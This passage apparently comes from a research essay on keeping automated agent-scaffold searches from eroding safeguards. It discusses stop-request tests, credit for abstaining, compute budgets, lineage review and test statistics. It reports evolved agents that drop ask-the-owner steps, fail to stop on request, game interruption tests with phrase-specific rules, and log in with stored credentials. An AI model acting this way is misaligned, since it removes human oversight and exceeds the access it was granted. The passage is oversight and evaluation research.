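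The significance test did best here because none of the deletions brought a real gain. It failed in a second environment, where the agent had three steps to clean up a server and one safeguard was to ask the owner before deleting anything. The main model solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Across three models that relied on asking the owner, the test accepted the removal of that safeguard in 15 of 20 proposals. This is the closest published result to a search removing a step that checks with a human, although the researchers inserted the deletions deliberately.

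Measuring the score more precisely made searches more likely to lose protection. When asking the owner lowered task success by 15 points, searches with 20 tasks per comparison kept protection in all six cases, while searches with 40 tasks lost it in all six. A larger sample makes real gains easier to detect, including the gain from dropping a safeguard. A more accurate score therefore does not replace an explicit condition on stopping.

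### Interruptions in scored runs

The third measure is to interrupt some scored runs and give credit for complying. The earlier comparison of scoring rules showed that this works only if an interrupted run earns credit for stopping and not for finishing. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, this measure also favours designs that stop more reliably than their parents.

But a score lets the search trade compliance for task success. Under that rule, the design that always stops scored 0.55 in the earlier example, where 10% of runs had interruptions. Suppose a new retry loop raises its success rate from 50% to 60% but lowers compliance from 100% to 60%. The score rises to 0.60, and the search would prefer the new design as long as compliance stayed above 10%. If half of all runs had interruptions, the old design would score higher, at 0.75 against 0.60, but only the other half of the runs would measure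 task success.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) treats security as a separate objective and searches for a range of scaffolds that balance security and function differently, without fixing in advance how much of one is worth giving up for the other. A designer could treat stopping the same way, though somebody would still have to choose a scaffold from the range. If some level of disobedience is unacceptable whatever the gain, a minimum standard in the acceptance rule is safer.

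A search could also raise an agent's score on the interruption test without making it stop reliably in other cases. If every interruption uses the same phrase, the proposer can write a prompt rule about that phrase. Such a rule might fail when a user words the request differently, since Hossain and Mahmud's prompts worked only on requests that used the prompts' own vocabulary. The final tests therefore need wordings and moments of interruption that do not appear in any log the proposer has read.

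### Unsolvable tasks and credit for giving up

The fourth measure is to include tasks that the agent cannot or should not complete, and to give credit for stopping on them. A success-rate score does not account for whether an agent recognises that a task is hopeless, or for the separate matter of whether it obeys a stop request.

The size of the credit for stopping determines when an agent scores better by stopping than by continuing. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0 and stopping scores c. An agent with a chance q of success scores q on average if it continues, so continuing is better only when q exceeds c. A penalty for failure has a similar effect. *TIAR* (2026), on training language models to abstain, considers a scheme with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If q is the chance of a right answer, answering scores 2q − 1 on average, so it is better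 than abstaining only when q exceeds 0.5.

This rule assumes that an agent gives up the credit for stopping if it continues. That fits an agent choosing between handing in a doubtful patch and admitting failure. But if the agent can try again, see that it failed and still receive the credit c, another attempt with chance q of success is worth q + (1 − q)c, which is more than c if there is any chance of success. The best design would then use every attempt it has before admitting failure, so credit for stopping would make it more honest but would not reduce its persistence.

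A penalty k for each attempt changes this. Another attempt is then worthwhile only while q(1 − c) > k. In the earlier example, half the tasks have a 0.6 chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The chance q that the next attempt succeeds falls from 0.30 at the start to 0.17 after one failure, 0.08 after two and 0.04 after three. With c = 0.3 and k = 0.05, q must exceed about 0.07, so the best design makes up to three attempts and then stops.

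If c is too high, the search will favour agents that do nothing. The DGM's first agent solved 20% of its tasks, so with c = 0.3 on every task, a scaffold that quit immediately would have outscored it. Projects that train models to abstain have had similar trouble, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) lists an "abstention trap" among the problems they report. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a larger reward for refusing questions that are harder for the model, and adjusts that reward with a penalty to keep training from collapsing. These methods show that the credit matters, but because they train the model's weights, they don't show how a scaffold search would respond to it.

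Paired tasks deal with the problem more directly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or a contradiction between two files. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. It gets credit only if it does both, so an agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses.

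The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should decline. The gap remained when Liu and colleagues tried other scaffolds with four of the models. Solving the first task in a pair did not make a model more likely to decline the second. When the reason to stop appeared partway through a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output.

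Nobody appears to have used such pairs as the score in a scaffold search. The main difficulty would be building them, because the score would penalise a capable agent for solving a task wrongly labelled unsolvable. Three annotators judged 94% to 98% of a sample of the AgentAbstain pairs well designed. A search might still favour agents that rely on superficial signs that a task is unsolvable, though changing only one detail per pair leaves fewer of these signs.

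### Comparisons at equal compute

The fifth measure is to give every design the same computing budget for each task. A shared maximum is not enough, because a single-attempt design would leave much of it unused and lose to one that retries. The simple scaffold must therefore also be allowed repeated attempts, up to the same budget, as in the earlier comparison with AHE. If the evolved scaffold does no better than this, the runner can handle the retries instead.

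*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of turns and trial runs the proposer may use in each round. This makes search methods comparable, but doesn't by itself equalise how much computing their agents use on a task. A cost term in the score is a looser alternative. *RobustSGPO* (2026) mentions one search, HARBOR, that takes cost into account when choosing among a bounded set of configurations.

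A tight budget can also lead a search to remove checks that the designer wants to keep. In the server environment that So and colleagues used, the four safeguards did not reduce the main model's success when it had four steps, but they eliminated most of it when the model had three. Searches with the significance test lost protection in 2 of 12 cases with four steps and in 7 of 12 with three. The time an agent spends asking for permission or responding to a user should therefore not count against its budget. The search could produce designs that disguise ordinary work as communication, so the runner itself would have to measure the exempt time.

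### The winner's ancestry

The sixth measure is to have a person read every change to stopping code between the initial scaffold and the winner. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends quarantining or reviewing edits that remain useful but suppress a required confirmation or weaken refusals. This review is manageable when lineages are short, like the DGM's, which average five changes. Self-Harness makes it easier by recording what each edit changed, which failure it was meant to fix and what it might break.

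Reviewers who read each change alone can miss faults that two changes cause together. One edit might make the agent check for stop requests only between attempts, which is harmless if an attempt takes two minutes. Another might let each attempt run for an hour. With both edits, a user who asks the agent to stop could wait most of an hour.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for changes to prompts, memory, skills and tools that were safe alone but caused a safety failure when combined. They found such failures in 22 of 157 pairs of changes on one banking benchmark, and in 19 of 1,243 pairs on a much broader benchmark. They also found 18 failures that required three changes. Five changes form 10 pairs and 10 triples, but fifty form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so a reviewer of a long lineage would do better to trace what happens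 to a stop request in the final code and use the history to explain anything odd.

The reviewer also has to check code that isn't obviously about stopping. When So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, on the agent with the login rules, all three final scaffolds kept the rules word for word, so a reviewer who compared only those rules would have found no change. But two of the scaffolds had rewritten the template for the agent's notes into an instruction to log in with whatever credentials were stored. With the weaker model, one of those two misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40, compared with none of 80 for the initial scaffold.

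### How many stop tests are enough

If a scaffold disobeys stop requests with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. With 95% confidence, a scaffold that passes 60 tests without a failure therefore disobeys at most about 5% of the time, and one that passes 300 disobeys at most about 1% of the time.

The tests have to be independent, and repeated tests of the same situation are not. Hossain and Mahmud tested six wordings six times each and estimate that the 36 cases provided little more evidence than six independent tests. Six independent tests without a failure would still be consistent with a disobedience rate of up to 39%.

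Selection weakens the evidence further. Suppose a search produces 80 candidates, and each disobeys 3% of the time. Each has a 0.97^100, or 4.8%, chance of passing 100 tests, so about four of the 80 will have a perfect record. A search that demands a perfect record will choose its winner from those four, which are no more obedient than the rest. The winner therefore needs tests that the search did not use. A design that disobeys 3% of the time has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of passing 300 new tests.

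Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same effect on ordinary scores, in searches that rewrote a model's instructions. When the search reused 16 test items, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

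Many searches don't keep such a set. Shen and colleagues criticise several systems for checking changes on the same failed tasks that prompted them, or on a subset of the training tasks. VERSE instead uses separate tasks for training, selection and the final test, and takes the final tasks from later releases of its benchmark.

Testing every candidate thoroughly would be expensive. At the DGM's price of about $6 per run, 100 stop tests for each of 80 candidates would cost about $47,000. If the interruption came halfway through the run on average, the tests would cost roughly half that, about as much as the DGM's entire search. Requiring a perfect record would also be harsh, since a design that disobeys only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of disobeying at least once in 100 tests.

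Many stop tests don't need a language model. A script that returns fixed replies is enough to test whether the scaffold delivers the stop request, catches the cancellation by mistake or starts another attempt. These tests need almost no compute, so a search could run them on every candidate and use the real model only for the finalists and for testing the effects of prompts. If the winner fails the fresh tests and the designer turns to the runner-up, the runner-up needs its own new set.
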